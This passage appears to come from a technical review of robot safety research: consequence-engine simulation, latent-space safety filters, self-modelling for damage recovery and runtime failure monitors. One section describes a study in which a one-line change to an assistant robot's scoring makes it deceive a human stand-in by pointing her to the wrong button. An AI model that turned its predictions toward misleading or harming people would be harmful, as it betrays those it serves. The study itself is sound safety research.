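The predictive robot also had better information than the reactive one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. The predictive robot received every other robot's position from the motion-capture system, while the reactive robot relied on sensors with a range of a few centimetres and had no rule about the 22-centimetre limit. A fairer comparison would use a reactive robot that had the same position data and the same limit, and steered away from nearby robots without simulating anything. Some of the fall from 25% to 2% would probably remain, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

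The simulator also had an easy task because it contained the exact control software of the five other robots. No such copy exists for pedestrians, although Blum and colleagues point out that simple rules can describe how people move in some crowds. Even with exact copies, the real robot spent about six times as large a share of its time in danger as the simulated robot, whose predictions and surroundings came from the same software.

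Looking further ahead wouldn't necessarily help, because prediction errors grow with time and, over a long enough period, nearly every action brings the simulated robot close to something. A robot that treated all those actions as unsafe would never move. The team therefore kept the look-ahead between 7.5 and 15 seconds, extending it after a safe prediction and shortening it after a dangerous one.

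Only one robot in the corridor made predictions. If two robots that both make predictions meet head-on, they might keep dodging to the same side, as pedestrians sometimes do. Winfield addressed this case in *The pedestrian experiment* (Robohub, 2018).

### Reversing the robot's aims

A robot that can predict harm can use the prediction to cause it as well as to prevent it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a guessing game for two humanoid robots. One played a person who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other played her assistant and knew the answer. It could go to either button, point to either button, or do nothing.

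About once a second, the assistant's software predicted where both robots would end up after each of these five actions. It scored each final position between 0 and 1, with a higher score for a greater distance from the wrong button. Let *h* be the person's score and *e* the assistant's own. The assistant then took the action with the highest value of *q*, which the researchers defined in three ways:

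- Helpful robot: *q* = *h*
- Competitive robot: *q* = *e*
- Aggressive robot: *q* = −*h*

The change took one line of code. The helpful robot pointed to the correct button whenever the "person" headed for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone. The competitive robot went to the correct button itself and sometimes blocked her way. The aggressive robot waited until she was heading for the correct button, then pointed to the wrong one, and she changed direction.

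The deception was bound to succeed, because the researchers had programmed the "person" to follow the assistant's advice. They called the result "hardly surprising". Their argument rests on the software's design, which uses the same predictions to help or harm someone and changes only how it scores them. The same reversal would work on a plain collision check, because a robot that can predict which actions cause collisions can also choose those actions to hit someone.

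Vanderelst and Winfield considered several protections, such as encrypting the ethical rules or making the robot confirm them with a secure server before using them. They doubted that these would stop a determined attacker, who could steal the keys. They accepted that people can also hack robots that lack explicit ethical rules, but argued that such robots are much harder to turn into weapons. They ended with "serious doubts" about building ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots.

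The researcher who reached this conclusion had argued four years earlier that safe and ethical robots might need this kind of machinery. However, the conclusion concerns deliberate misuse, and is not evidence that an uncompromised robot with a consequence engine has more accidents.

### Learning what a failure looks like

The e-pucks' simulator was hand-built, and it detected danger from the positions of a few robots and a hole. Many household accidents are harder to describe. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) studies how to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. The arm has to touch the bag, so a rule against contact wouldn't work. It is also extremely difficult to write equations for how loose sweets move inside a soft bag, where the cameras can't see them.

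They trained a world model on recordings of the robot instead. The model compresses the camera images into a long list of numbers, known as a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. A method from control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability then gives every latent state a safety value:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

- z is the present latent state.
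- a is an action the robot could take.
- f(z, a) is the latent state that the world model predicts after that action.
- l(z) is a failure score that a neural network learned from labelled images. It is negative if the failure has already happened.
- V(z) is the worst failure score the robot will meet from now on if it always acts as safely as possible.

A negative V means a failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose the robot is gripping the bag by its closed end, and l is 0.8. If it lifts slowly, it reaches a state where l is 0.5 and it can safely hold still, so V there is 0.5. If it pulls sharply, the sweets are still in the bag a moment later and l is 0.6. But every action from that point leads to a spill, where l is −1, so V after the sharp pull is min{0.6, −1} = −1. V in the present state is min{0.8, max{0.5, −1}} = 0.5, because the robot can still choose to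 lift slowly.

The safety filter uses V to check each proposed action. It lets the action through if the predicted next state has a V above a small margin (0.3 in the tests with the real arm). Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest V. Winfield's reassurance doesn't apply here, because this filter can make the robot do something its controller would never have chosen.

The latent states are too large for V to be calculated exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it by training inside the world model. This avoids spilling real sweets, but it means any assurance holds only for the world as the model represents it.

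Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Working from images, the filter missed about 1.4% of the states from which a crash was unavoidable and raised false alarms for about 2.7% of the safe ones. They then started the car from 250 states from which the exact solution could prevent a crash. The filter's own actions prevented a crash in 240 cases, compared with 246 for a filter with access to the car's true position.

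In a harder simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The team ran 50 trials with each controller and also tested an alternative filter, which blocks an action when its estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

| Controller | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Rival filter, loose threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
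| Rival filter, strict threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Both filters used the same world model, so their different results come from how they used its predictions. With the strict threshold, the other filter prevented a few more accidents but left most of the work undone. The latent safety filter did better on both counts. It still let a block fall in one run out of five, and 50 trials are too few to measure its advantage precisely.

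For the real arm, the team recorded 1,300 movement sequences, including 150 in which the robot spilled the sweets. When a person controlled the arm remotely, the filter prevented a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag and slowed sideways movements, but did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

The team also tested two automatic controllers. They trained a weak one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this controller often spilled about 85% of the contents. Adding the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, from 11 in 15 to about 4 in 15. In all but one of the remaining spills, the robot lost less than 5% of the sweets.

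A strong controller, trained on careful demonstrations, lost one sweet in 15 runs both with the filter and without it. The filter therefore didn't interfere with a good controller, but it had almost no spills to prevent. Better demonstrations reduced spills more than the filter did. The filter made a large improvement only to a controller that the researchers had designed to fail, which is weak evidence of how much it would help a product that already works fairly well.

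### Predictions that look safe for lack of data

A learned model is reliable only where it has enough data. Nakamura and colleagues repeated the driving test with training data in which the car never turned right. The resulting filter was too cautious, because it classified a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could have saved the car.

Other gaps make a filter too optimistic. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model of a car that had to avoid two regions, but left out any examples of the car entering one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car "teleported" to a safe place. The formula for V tends to select such impossible escapes, just as the route planner in the earlier example always chose the route with the unmapped tram line.

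A check on whether the predicted state looks familiar won't catch this, because the car has landed in a perfectly ordinary place. Seo and colleagues check the step that led there. They train several neural networks, from different random starting points, to make the same prediction. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to disagree where they had little. The researchers measure this disagreement, u, in a way that excludes ordinary randomness in the outcome. They then replace the failure score l(z) with

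min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. For example, if κ is 1, ε is 0.4 and u is 0.9, the new score is at most −0.5. The filter then treats the prediction as a failure however safe it looks, and steers the robot towards actions whose results the model can predict.

Seo and colleagues choose ε using recordings held back from training, setting it so that a chosen share of familiar predictions, perhaps 95%, falls below it. This controls false alarms, but it can't guarantee that the filter will detect a new hazard, because the researchers have no examples of unknown hazards to calibrate it with, and the networks may all make the same mistake. In simulations and in tests with a real arm, including one where a person played Jenga by remote control, they found that the filter steered away from both known and unseen hazards.

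Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, adjust the filter's caution while the robot is running. Their software compares the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the latest camera image. It uses recent errors to estimate a range of states the robot could plausibly be in, and takes the lowest safety value in that range. A run of bad predictions widens the range and makes the filter more cautious. However, the method can respond only after it observes an error, so it offers little protection if the first bad prediction causes an accident.

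Both methods trade some usefulness for safety, as the rival filter did in the block test. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines how much usefulness is lost.

### Keeping the model up to date

An accurate model may become wrong when the robot's surroundings change. The experiments so far update positions very often. The e-pucks' simulator received new ones twice a second, so the rescuer could reach a "human" that didn't travel in a perfectly straight line. But Winfield and colleagues had programmed the arena itself in advance, and they acknowledged that the robot could not respond to changes in it. If someone had moved the hole, the robot would have avoided the old location and driven into the new one.

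To cope with such changes, which it has often made itself, a robot must also update its record of which objects exist and where they belong. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Brown University, gives three conditions for trusting a robot: its internal model of the world matches reality, it has understood the request, and its actions have had the intended effects.

Quartey's system, REALM, maintains an editable three-dimensional scene and revises it in three steps. It first uses the robot's plan to predict which object will move and where. If the plan is to move a plant pot, for example, the pot must appear in its new place. Next, it uses visual evidence to correct the affected part of the scene, such as the ground the pot had hidden. Finally, it commits the revised scene, which the robot uses to plan its next task. The system keeps a history of the changes,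 so revisions can be undone. Quartey demonstrated the process on a garden scene over two successive instructions.

The separate steps matter because updating the scene can also introduce errors. If the pot slips from the gripper and the software records it as being in its intended position, the new scene is less accurate than the old one. A plan predicts only the effects of the robot's own actions, so the robot needs new observations to learn about other changes.

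A robot's model of how things move can become outdated as well. Worn brakes or a heavier load would make a delivery robot's stopping distance longer than its model predicts, even with a perfect map. Cao and Bansal's filter would make the robot act more cautiously in response to the resulting errors, but it wouldn't correct the model.

To measure how updating affects safety, researchers could give the same robot an outdated model in half of its runs and an updated one in the other half, then count collisions and dropped objects. They would also need some runs in which nothing had changed, to detect any harm from mistaken updates.

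### What the CAVAA project measured

The European "Awareness inside" programme also funded CAVAA (Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture), a project built around internal simulation. It aims to combine perception, memory and inference into an "internal virtual world" for robots and software agents. According to CORDIS's *Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture*, the European Commission's summary of the project's work from October 2023 to March 2025, the team had built and benchmarked modules for self-regulation, mapping and memory, and had trained the mapping module in a warehouse environment.

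The team compared its simulation component with data on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, and found that the component could explain many patterns in how the region replays past experience. The team also produced standard measures of awareness for animals and machines, and aligned them with people's subjective judgements.

Neither result measures harm. A simulation can resemble brain activity and still fail to predict that a robot will hit a shelf, and people may judge a clumsy robot to be highly aware. CAVAA's planned tests of robot foraging and social robotics are more relevant because they are meant to examine trade-offs such as efficiency against robustness. The summary gives no figures for these tests.

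## Can a robot recover from damage by modelling its own body?

The simulator in Winfield's robots modelled the robot as its designers had built it. If a wheel had jammed, the simulated robot would have driven straight on while the real one went round in circles. A robot that plans with a model of its body therefore needs a way to cope when its body changes.

A damaged robot can try to work out what has changed and correct its model of its body. It can also look for a movement that still works, as a person with a sprained ankle limps without knowing which ligament has torn. Researchers have built robots of both kinds, and one team has compared the two approaches on the same machine.

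### Choosing the most informative movement

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated the first approach in 2006 with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Earlier robots had needed a great many trials to recover from damage. Bongard told Scientific American that this would be too risky for a planetary rover, which might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

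The robot started without knowing how its parts were connected, and learned this in a repeated cycle:

1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. Its software generated 15 candidate models of the body and adjusted them to match the tilts recorded so far.
3. The software searched for the movement on which those models disagreed most.
4. The robot made that movement, and the software revised or discarded the models that had predicted the tilt badly.

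Suppose two models remain, one with four whole legs and one with a shortened leg. For one movement they predict tilts of 4 and 5 degrees, a difference a sensor can hardly detect. For another they predict 3 and 15 degrees. The robot makes the second movement and measures a tilt of 14 degrees, which practically rules out the model with four whole legs. In the experiment, the software used the best model to plan a gait after 16 movements.

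The team compared this method with two others that also used 16 movements and a similar amount of computing. In one, the robot made 16 random movements and then built its models. In the other, it alternated random movements with modelling. In 30 runs of each method, the robot found the correct layout of its body 13 times when it chose its movements, compared with 7 and 8 times when it moved at random. A gap of that size could be due to chance.

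The results were clearer after the team removed the lower part of one leg. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimetres long. The robot's estimate of the leg's length was off by an average of 2.2 centimetres when it chose its movements, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 centimetres with the two random methods.

The team used the best model of the undamaged robot to plan 30 gaits, then ran each on the physical robot to test whether the model was good enough for walking. The robot generally moved forward, while 30 random movements showed no forward trend, but the distances didn't match the model's predictions. After the damage, the robot planned a new gait with the corrected model and moved forward again.

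Bongard and his colleagues gave the robot no information about which leg would break, but after the damage, the software could change only the sizes of the limbs in its model, not their layout. It could represent a shortened leg, but not a motor that had stopped responding.

The experiment is good evidence that well-chosen movements produce a more accurate self-model. But all three methods built a self-model, so the experiment did not compare robots with and without one.

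### Rebuilding the model against other ways to recover

Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, compared their own implementation of the 2006 method with a local search on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. The local search uses no self-model. It tries a gait, changes it slightly and keeps the changes that help.

The T-Resilience method uses a simulation of the intact robot and never corrects it. The robot tries 25 gaits, and the software learns which kinds of gait perform differently in reality than in the simulation. It then looks for fast gaits that should perform the same in both. If a leg is missing, gaits that depend on it won't match the simulation, so the search moves towards gaits that hardly use that leg, even though the software never identifies the missing leg.

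The table shows how many centimetres the robot walked in three seconds. Except for the old gait, the distances are medians of five runs, calculated from the published differences between methods, so they may be off by a centimetre. The local search and T-Resilience each had about 20 minutes. The column for the rebuilt model shows the better of two versions with different time limits.

| Condition | Old gait | Rebuilt body model | Local search | T-Resilience |
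|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 | 12 | 31 | 76 |
| One leg unpowered | 26 | 19 | 28 | 61 |
| One leg shortened | 25 | −18 (backwards) | 27 | 45 |
| Hind leg missing | 0 | 0 | 28 | 30 |
| Middle leg missing | 15 | Not tested | 23 | 65 |
| Two legs missing | 10 | Not tested | 35 | 45 |

With one leg unpowered, the robot would have gone further by keeping its old gait than by rebuilding its model. Koos and colleagues found two causes. The software sometimes settled on the wrong body shape, and gaits that worked in the simulation often made the real robot fall over or walk backwards. Roboticists call the second problem the reality gap. It can occur even when the simulated legs are the right length, because the simulation may still model foot slip incorrectly.

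The researchers who reported these results were testing their own method against their own copy of a competing one. They did five runs per condition, which is very few, and a body with 18 motors is harder to model than one with eight. A full run of the self-modelling method took about 250 minutes. Nearly all of that was computing, which would be much faster on today's hardware. The robot had to move for only 3.6 minutes, compared with 6.3 for T-Resilience.

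T-Resilience did not clearly beat the local search when the robot had a shortened leg or a missing hind leg. Koos and colleagues thought a corrected model might help with the missing hind leg, because losing it changes the robot's balance so much that the old simulation is a poor guide. T-Resilience did use a self-model, although an outdated one, so the experiment counts against rebuilding the model after damage but not against having one.

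### A map of 13,000 gaits

Two of the same researchers soon developed a much faster method, which does most of the computing before the robot is damaged (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014, *Robots that can adapt like animals*).

The six-legged robot's gait depends on 36 numbers, which set the timing and size of the joint movements. The team sorted gaits by the share of time each foot spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With six legs, that makes 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types. The software simulated an intact robot walking with random gaits and stored the fastest of each type. It then repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed some of its numbers, and kept the new version if it was the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on one computer, it had a map of roughly 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

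When the robot's performance drops, it tries the most promising gait in the map for five seconds and measures its speed. The software then revises its predictions for similar gaits too. After one trial, the new prediction for any gait is approximately

new prediction = old prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait)

where k is the similarity between the two gaits. With the team's settings, k is about 0.75 if one foot spends 25 percentage points more time on the ground, and only 0.06 if the difference for that foot is 100 points.

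For example, the map might predict a speed of 0.32 metres a second for gait A, but the robot has lost a leg and manages only 0.04, a shortfall of 0.28. Gait B is very similar to A, so its prediction falls by three-quarters of that shortfall, from 0.30 to 0.09. Gait C doesn't rely on the missing leg, so its prediction falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. After testing only gait A, the robot can skip many gaits similar to it.

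The software tries C next. It also gives a small bonus to gaits whose speed is still uncertain, so that it doesn't overlook an unfamiliar type. It stops when the robot has reached at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

The team ran this search 40 times on the real robot in each of six conditions. The table compares the median speed the robot reached with the speed of a standard hand-designed gait.

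| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. Most runs matched the paper's claim of "less than two minutes", but the slowest 5% took at least 134 seconds. The team also tested a robot arm with 14 different joint faults. It usually learned to reach a bin again in under 30 seconds.

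The standard gait is a weak baseline because it can't adapt. In a more informative test, the same kind of search ran directly on the 36 numbers, without the map, and found no working gaits. The robot's speed of recovery therefore depended on what the software had learned beforehand about the robot's abilities.

### A model of the body or a model of abilities?

Cully and colleagues showed that a robot can recover from damage without diagnosing it. This is a serious objection to the idea that self-diagnosis is necessary, but a much weaker one to self-models, since a self-model can represent a machine's abilities as well as its body. The map predicts what the robot can do, and the search corrects those predictions after damage. Cully and colleagues themselves called the simulator and the software that updates the predictions "predictive models".

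The more tasks a robot has, the more useful a model of its body becomes compared with the map. The map covers fast walking on flat ground. If a six-legged delivery robot loses a leg, the map won't show whether it can still step over a ten-centimetre kerb or carry a heavy parcel, and engineers would need to prepare another map for each task. They could use one accurate model of the body for all of these tasks, and a mechanic could use it to identify which part to replace.

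The map also contains only gaits that the software found for an intact robot. If none of them works after the damage, the search fails. A six-legged robot can usually walk after losing a leg, so its recovery is partly due to its spare legs. No model would let a two-wheeled delivery robot keep driving after it loses a wheel.

Trial and error also carries a risk that the speeds don't reflect, because each trial is a real movement by a damaged robot. *Robots that can adapt like animals* reports that some damage could make the robot flip over, and the software then scored the trial as zero and tried the next gait. In Koos and colleagues' tests with a missing hind leg, about half of the 25 trial gaits tipped the robot. This is acceptable in a laboratory. Eight trials are few enough to answer most of Bongard's worry about the rover, but one of them could still send it over the cliff.

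*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) points out that Cully's method responds only after damage has occurred, and that the robot may walk badly during its first trials. The paper instead proposes a gait, used from the start, that performs well on average over a range of possible damage. But engineers then have to decide which damage is likely. For the test on a real six-legged robot, the researchers considered damage only to the two rear legs.

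### Learning the body's shape from cameras

Since the 2006 experiment, Lipson's group has replaced its simple models of jointed limbs with neural networks that learn the robot's shape from images. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues surrounded a robot arm with five depth cameras, which record distance as well as an image. The arm moved at random through 7,888 poses, which took more than 17 hours at about eight seconds each. The network learned to predict which points in space the arm would occupy for any set of joint angles.

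A model of this kind matters for safety because the robot can use it to check whether any part of its body will hit something. In a simulated test, the model predicted that 95 planned paths around a block would be free of collisions, but the arm hit the block on three of them.

The team then disconnected one of the real arm's motors, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees, and separately attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. In both cases, the observed shape no longer matched the prediction. To find the cause, the software searched for the joint angles that would best explain what the cameras recorded. It diagnosed a failed motor if one angle always differed from the command, and a change in the arm's shape if all the angles matched.

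The software could make this diagnosis from one three-dimensional observation, but only because the researchers had limited it to two possible answers. They left more complex faults, and combinations of the two, for later work. Correcting the model took 50 new observations and about eight minutes of computing.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used only one ordinary camera. They trained the model on 10,000 images of an arm with four joints, then replaced one part with a bent one to imitate damage from an overload. The images no longer matched the model's predictions. The team retrained it with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and the error fell as training went on. The camera stood a metre from an arm painted to stand out against a plain background, and a robot at work would rarely have such a clear view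 of itself.

Both teams measured recovery by how closely the model matched the body again, not by whether the arm could go back to work. Neither team compared its method with another way of recovering. Cully's search, for example, might have had an arm reaching for objects again before the camera had taken its first hundred images.

A corrected model of the arm's shape is still useful for safety. If a 20-centimetre section of the arm bends by 10 degrees, its far end moves by about 3.5 centimetres. The robot could learn by trial and error to reach the bin again without any record that its elbow now sticks out into the space where somebody is standing.

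Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, modelled the movement of a legged robot with 12 joints using only a camera on its front. Given five successive images and a proposed set of motor commands, their model predicts how far the robot will move and turn. About five times a second, the robot compared 100 sets of commands and carried out the best one.

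The real robot walked better with this model than with a version that used a motion sensor instead of images, although each method had only three trials. The team also damaged the robot, and it could walk again after they retrained the model on new video. This test measured recovery by movement, which is more convincing than a match between images. *BendGS* (2026) extended self-modelling to continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like an elephant's trunk.

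### Adjusting while walking

The methods described above all interrupt the robot's work while it makes test movements or retrains a model. Many newer walking robots adjust without stopping. Engineers train a neural network in simulation on thousands of slightly different bodies, some with heavier loads, weaker motors or more slippery feet. The network's input includes the last few commands and the joint movements that followed them.

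Suppose the network commands the left knee to bend by 20 degrees and the knee bends by only 12. In training, this happened mostly to robots with weak motors, and stronger commands helped. The network therefore sends stronger commands, perhaps within a fraction of a second. It has adapted to the weak motor even though the software contains no explicit statement that the left knee is weak.

Such a network has an implicit self-model at best. Its internal values must contain some information about the body's state, or it couldn't respond differently to a weak motor and a strong one. As with an implicit world model, engineers would have to extract this information before they could use it, for example to give a mechanic a diagnosis.

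Engineers also have to anticipate the general kinds of fault, because they choose how the simulated bodies vary. A network trained on simulated motors at between 70 and 100% of full strength will probably cope with one at 80%. A missing leg is outside that network's training and may require a completely different gait. Cully's search has an advantage here because it can jump to a distant part of the map, while the network only adjusts in ways that worked in training.

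The comparison by Koos and colleagues doesn't settle whether an explicit model would do better. Their implicit method took about 20 minutes to search for a new gait, and they tested it against an explicit model from 2006. A fair test today would give both kinds of controller the same sensors and training simulations, then damage the robot in some ways the simulations had included and some they had not. It should measure falls as well as speed. I expect the implicit controller to win on familiar faults, where its quick response matters most, and the explicit model to have its best chance on unfamiliar ones.

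### Replacing the function of a failed part

A robot can also lose a sensor or a program while its body stays intact. Changing its gait will not help then, but another component may be able to do the same job. To find it, the robot needs a functional self-model, which records what each component does and which combinations of components can carry out a task.

*Can I do it?* (Sijs, Hernandez-Corbato and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that searches a house for fire victims. It can look for them with a camera and object-detection software, which works well in daylight, or listen for them with a microphone and speech-recognition software, which works better in a dark, quiet house. The paper's software stores both configurations, the conditions each one needs, and current measurements of how well each component is working. It then selects a configuration that should meet the required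 standard.

This work builds on research into metacontrol, in which a second controller supervises the components of the first and rearranges them when one fails. Researchers applied a metacontroller to an underwater vehicle in 2021. Sijs and colleagues praise the functional model behind it but identify two weaknesses. The model describes only the inside of the robot, so it can't relate a component's performance to outside conditions. It also reduces each component's measured quality to either "available" or "unavailable".

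Both weaknesses could matter for a delivery robot whose ultrasonic sensors fail. A functional model might list the camera as a substitute for detecting nearby obstacles, which is sensible by day. At night, a model of only the robot's interior would still mark the camera as available because it still works, and the robot would keep driving even though it could barely see obstacles. If the model also included the light level, the robot could stop instead.

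Sijs and colleagues implemented their system on a real robot, which could report whether it was able to do a given task to the required standard. A robot could pass this test of self-assessment without recovering from any fault.

*Enhancing Resilience in Robotic Systems Through Self-Awareness and Adaptive Recovery* (Wu, Morozov and Kahl, 2025) focuses on recovery. The robot monitors its internal state and tries to catch an error before it spreads beyond one "skill chain", a set of components that together deliver a service. If the robot has spare components, it forms a new chain. It can then return to an earlier state in which everything worked, or carry on and deliver the service in a different way.

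Whether a robot turns back or carries on after a failure can affect safety. A delivery robot whose camera software crashes one metre into a road should probably return to the kerb, but if it is one metre from the far side, carrying on is safer. To choose correctly, the robot needs a model of the road as well as a list of its working parts.

Wu and colleagues present the framework as a concept and demonstrate it on example systems. To show that it improves resilience, researchers would need to compare it with a simpler fallback, such as restarting the failed program or stopping, under the same faults. Restarting is a strong baseline because it fixes many software faults without any model of what the program was for. Reconfiguration also depends on engineers having supplied an alternative and recorded it correctly. A robot can cope with a camera that fails for an unexpected reason only if engineers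 anticipated that it might have to work without the camera.

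## Can a robot tell that it is failing or about to fail?

A robot can fail even when all its motors, cameras and programs are working. Many recent robots learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from camera images. A vision-language-action model is a large network of this kind that also takes a verbal instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink". *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models succeed at up to 80–90% of the tasks they were trained on, but at only 30–60% of new ones.

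When such a robot goes wrong, it often carries on with the task. In some of Gu and colleagues' simulations, the robot missed the object it was meant to grasp, then moved as if to put it down. Engineers also can't write a rule for every mistake. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates six ways a single robot failed to put a square nut on a peg: it dropped the nut early, dropped it late, never picked it up, or left it on the peg at one of three wrong angles.

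Researchers have therefore looked for more general signs that a robot is failing or about to fail. Their runtime monitors convert such a sign into a numerical failure score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### Where the warning signs come from

Many of these networks make a plan by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in small steps until they form a short sequence of movements. Different starting numbers can lead to different plans that are equally good, such as reaching to the left or to the right of a bottle. A monitor has to distinguish a robot with two good options from one without a reliable plan.

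**Disagreement among networks.** Seo and colleagues' safety filter compared several networks that predict the results of actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares networks that choose the movements. The networks all start from the same partly finished plan, and each computes the next adjustment to it. The software squares the difference between these adjustments and multiplies it by s/(1 − s), where s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished plan. A difference of 2 units at s = 0.5 adds 1 × 2² = 4 to the disagreement score, while a difference of 1 unit at s = 0.9 adds 9 × 1² = 9. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the networks agree about the nearly finished plan.

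Running several copies of a large network takes a lot of computation. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes this approach as often impractical for large vision-language-action models, although Römer and colleagues need only a few copies. Training one network to predict both the movements and the size of its own errors takes less computation. *LM-X* (2026) does this, but warns that the estimate does not certify safety in unfamiliar situations. The network learns how large its errors are on its training examples, which are a poor guide to its errors elsewhere.

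One technique measures how unfamiliar an image is by comparing the outputs of two networks. The first has fixed random connections, so its output is meaningless but always the same for the same image. Engineers train the second to copy that output on images from successful runs. The second network copies less accurately on images unlike those, so a larger gap between the two outputs indicates a less familiar image.

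Xu and colleagues' method, logpZO, trains a network to convert familiar observations into random noise. If the noise consists of 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution, their squares should add up to about 100. A total of 400 would suggest that the robot is seeing something new. But robots can often cope with new situations, so relying on this signal alone can cause many false alarms.

A robot may be in difficulty if its new plan conflicts with its previous one. If it plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again, the second half of the old plan covers the same period as the first half of the new one. The two conflict if, for example, the old plan was to take a cup by the handle and the new one is to take it by the rim. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced a monitor called STAC that compares batches of old and new plans, because any single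 plan is partly random. In Xu and colleagues' tests, STAC drew 256 plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, instead measure how scattered the plans are at one moment. They sort the planned positions into bins and calculate the entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups. If five of ten plans put the gripper 10 centimetres to the left and five put it 10 centimetres to the right, the variance is large but the entropy is only 1 bit. If one plan falls in each of ten neighbouring bins, the entropy is 3.3 bits, even though the variance may be much smaller.

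A robot can also be consistently wrong, for example by pushing steadily against a locked drawer. STAC's designers therefore added a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to check whether the robot is making progress. Römer and colleagues object that such monitors flag an error only after it has become visible.

**Mismatch between predicted and observed images.** Cao and Bansal's filter, described earlier, compares the state its world model predicted with the one inferred from the latest image. World-action models, a newer type of network, produce predicted images along with movements, so engineers could compare those images with the camera's. If the prediction shows a cup in the gripper and the camera shows it on the table, something has gone wrong. However, this check would miss a failure that the model correctly predicted, such as the cup falling, because the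 images would match.

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise failure in the predicted states themselves. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier system by Liu and colleagues that did this, but it had to learn from recordings of failures.

**Patterns in the network's internal activity.** Gu and colleagues plotted the internal values of a vision-language-action model while it carried out ten tasks. During failures on different tasks, the values moved into the same region, which the researchers called the "failure zone". In one run, the values were normal until the robot dropped a pot. The researchers trained a small additional network to recognise this region. It takes less than a millisecond per step, but training it requires examples of failed runs as well as successful ones.

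Companies might not give outsiders access to a model's internal values. *ActProbe* (2026) presents a detector that reads only the movement commands the model sends to the robot.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers could choose a threshold by trial and error. Many of these researchers use conformal prediction instead, a statistical method that limits the false alarm rate without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. In its simplest form, it works like this:

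1. Run the robot until it has succeeded nine times, and note the highest failure score in each run. Suppose the nine values, in order, are 31, 35, 38, 40, 44, 47, 52, 60 and 75.
2. Choose the largest acceptable false alarm rate, say 20%.
3. Calculate (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.20) = 8, and use the eighth value, 60, as the threshold.
4. In later runs, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds 60.

If the next successful run is like the nine earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 60 only if it ranks first or second, which has a 2 in 10 chance. This 20% is an average over all the sets of nine runs the engineers might have collected, so the chance for this particular threshold may be somewhat higher or lower.

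By the same argument, a lower limit requires more successful runs, and a limit of 5% needs at least 19. Xu and colleagues had between 12 and 23 for this step in their hardware tests. Römer and colleagues had only ten for each real task, so they couldn't set a limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

A single threshold also has to be high enough for the hardest moment of the task, such as the grasp, which makes it too high for the rest. Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary with time. They use some of the successful runs to calculate the average score at each moment and how much it normally varies, and the other successful runs to set how far above the average the threshold should be. With this kind of threshold, STAC raised its alarm in the nut-and-peg task at step 119 on average, instead of step 352. Successful runs took 151 steps on average, so the original alarm came long after a working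 robot would have finished.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

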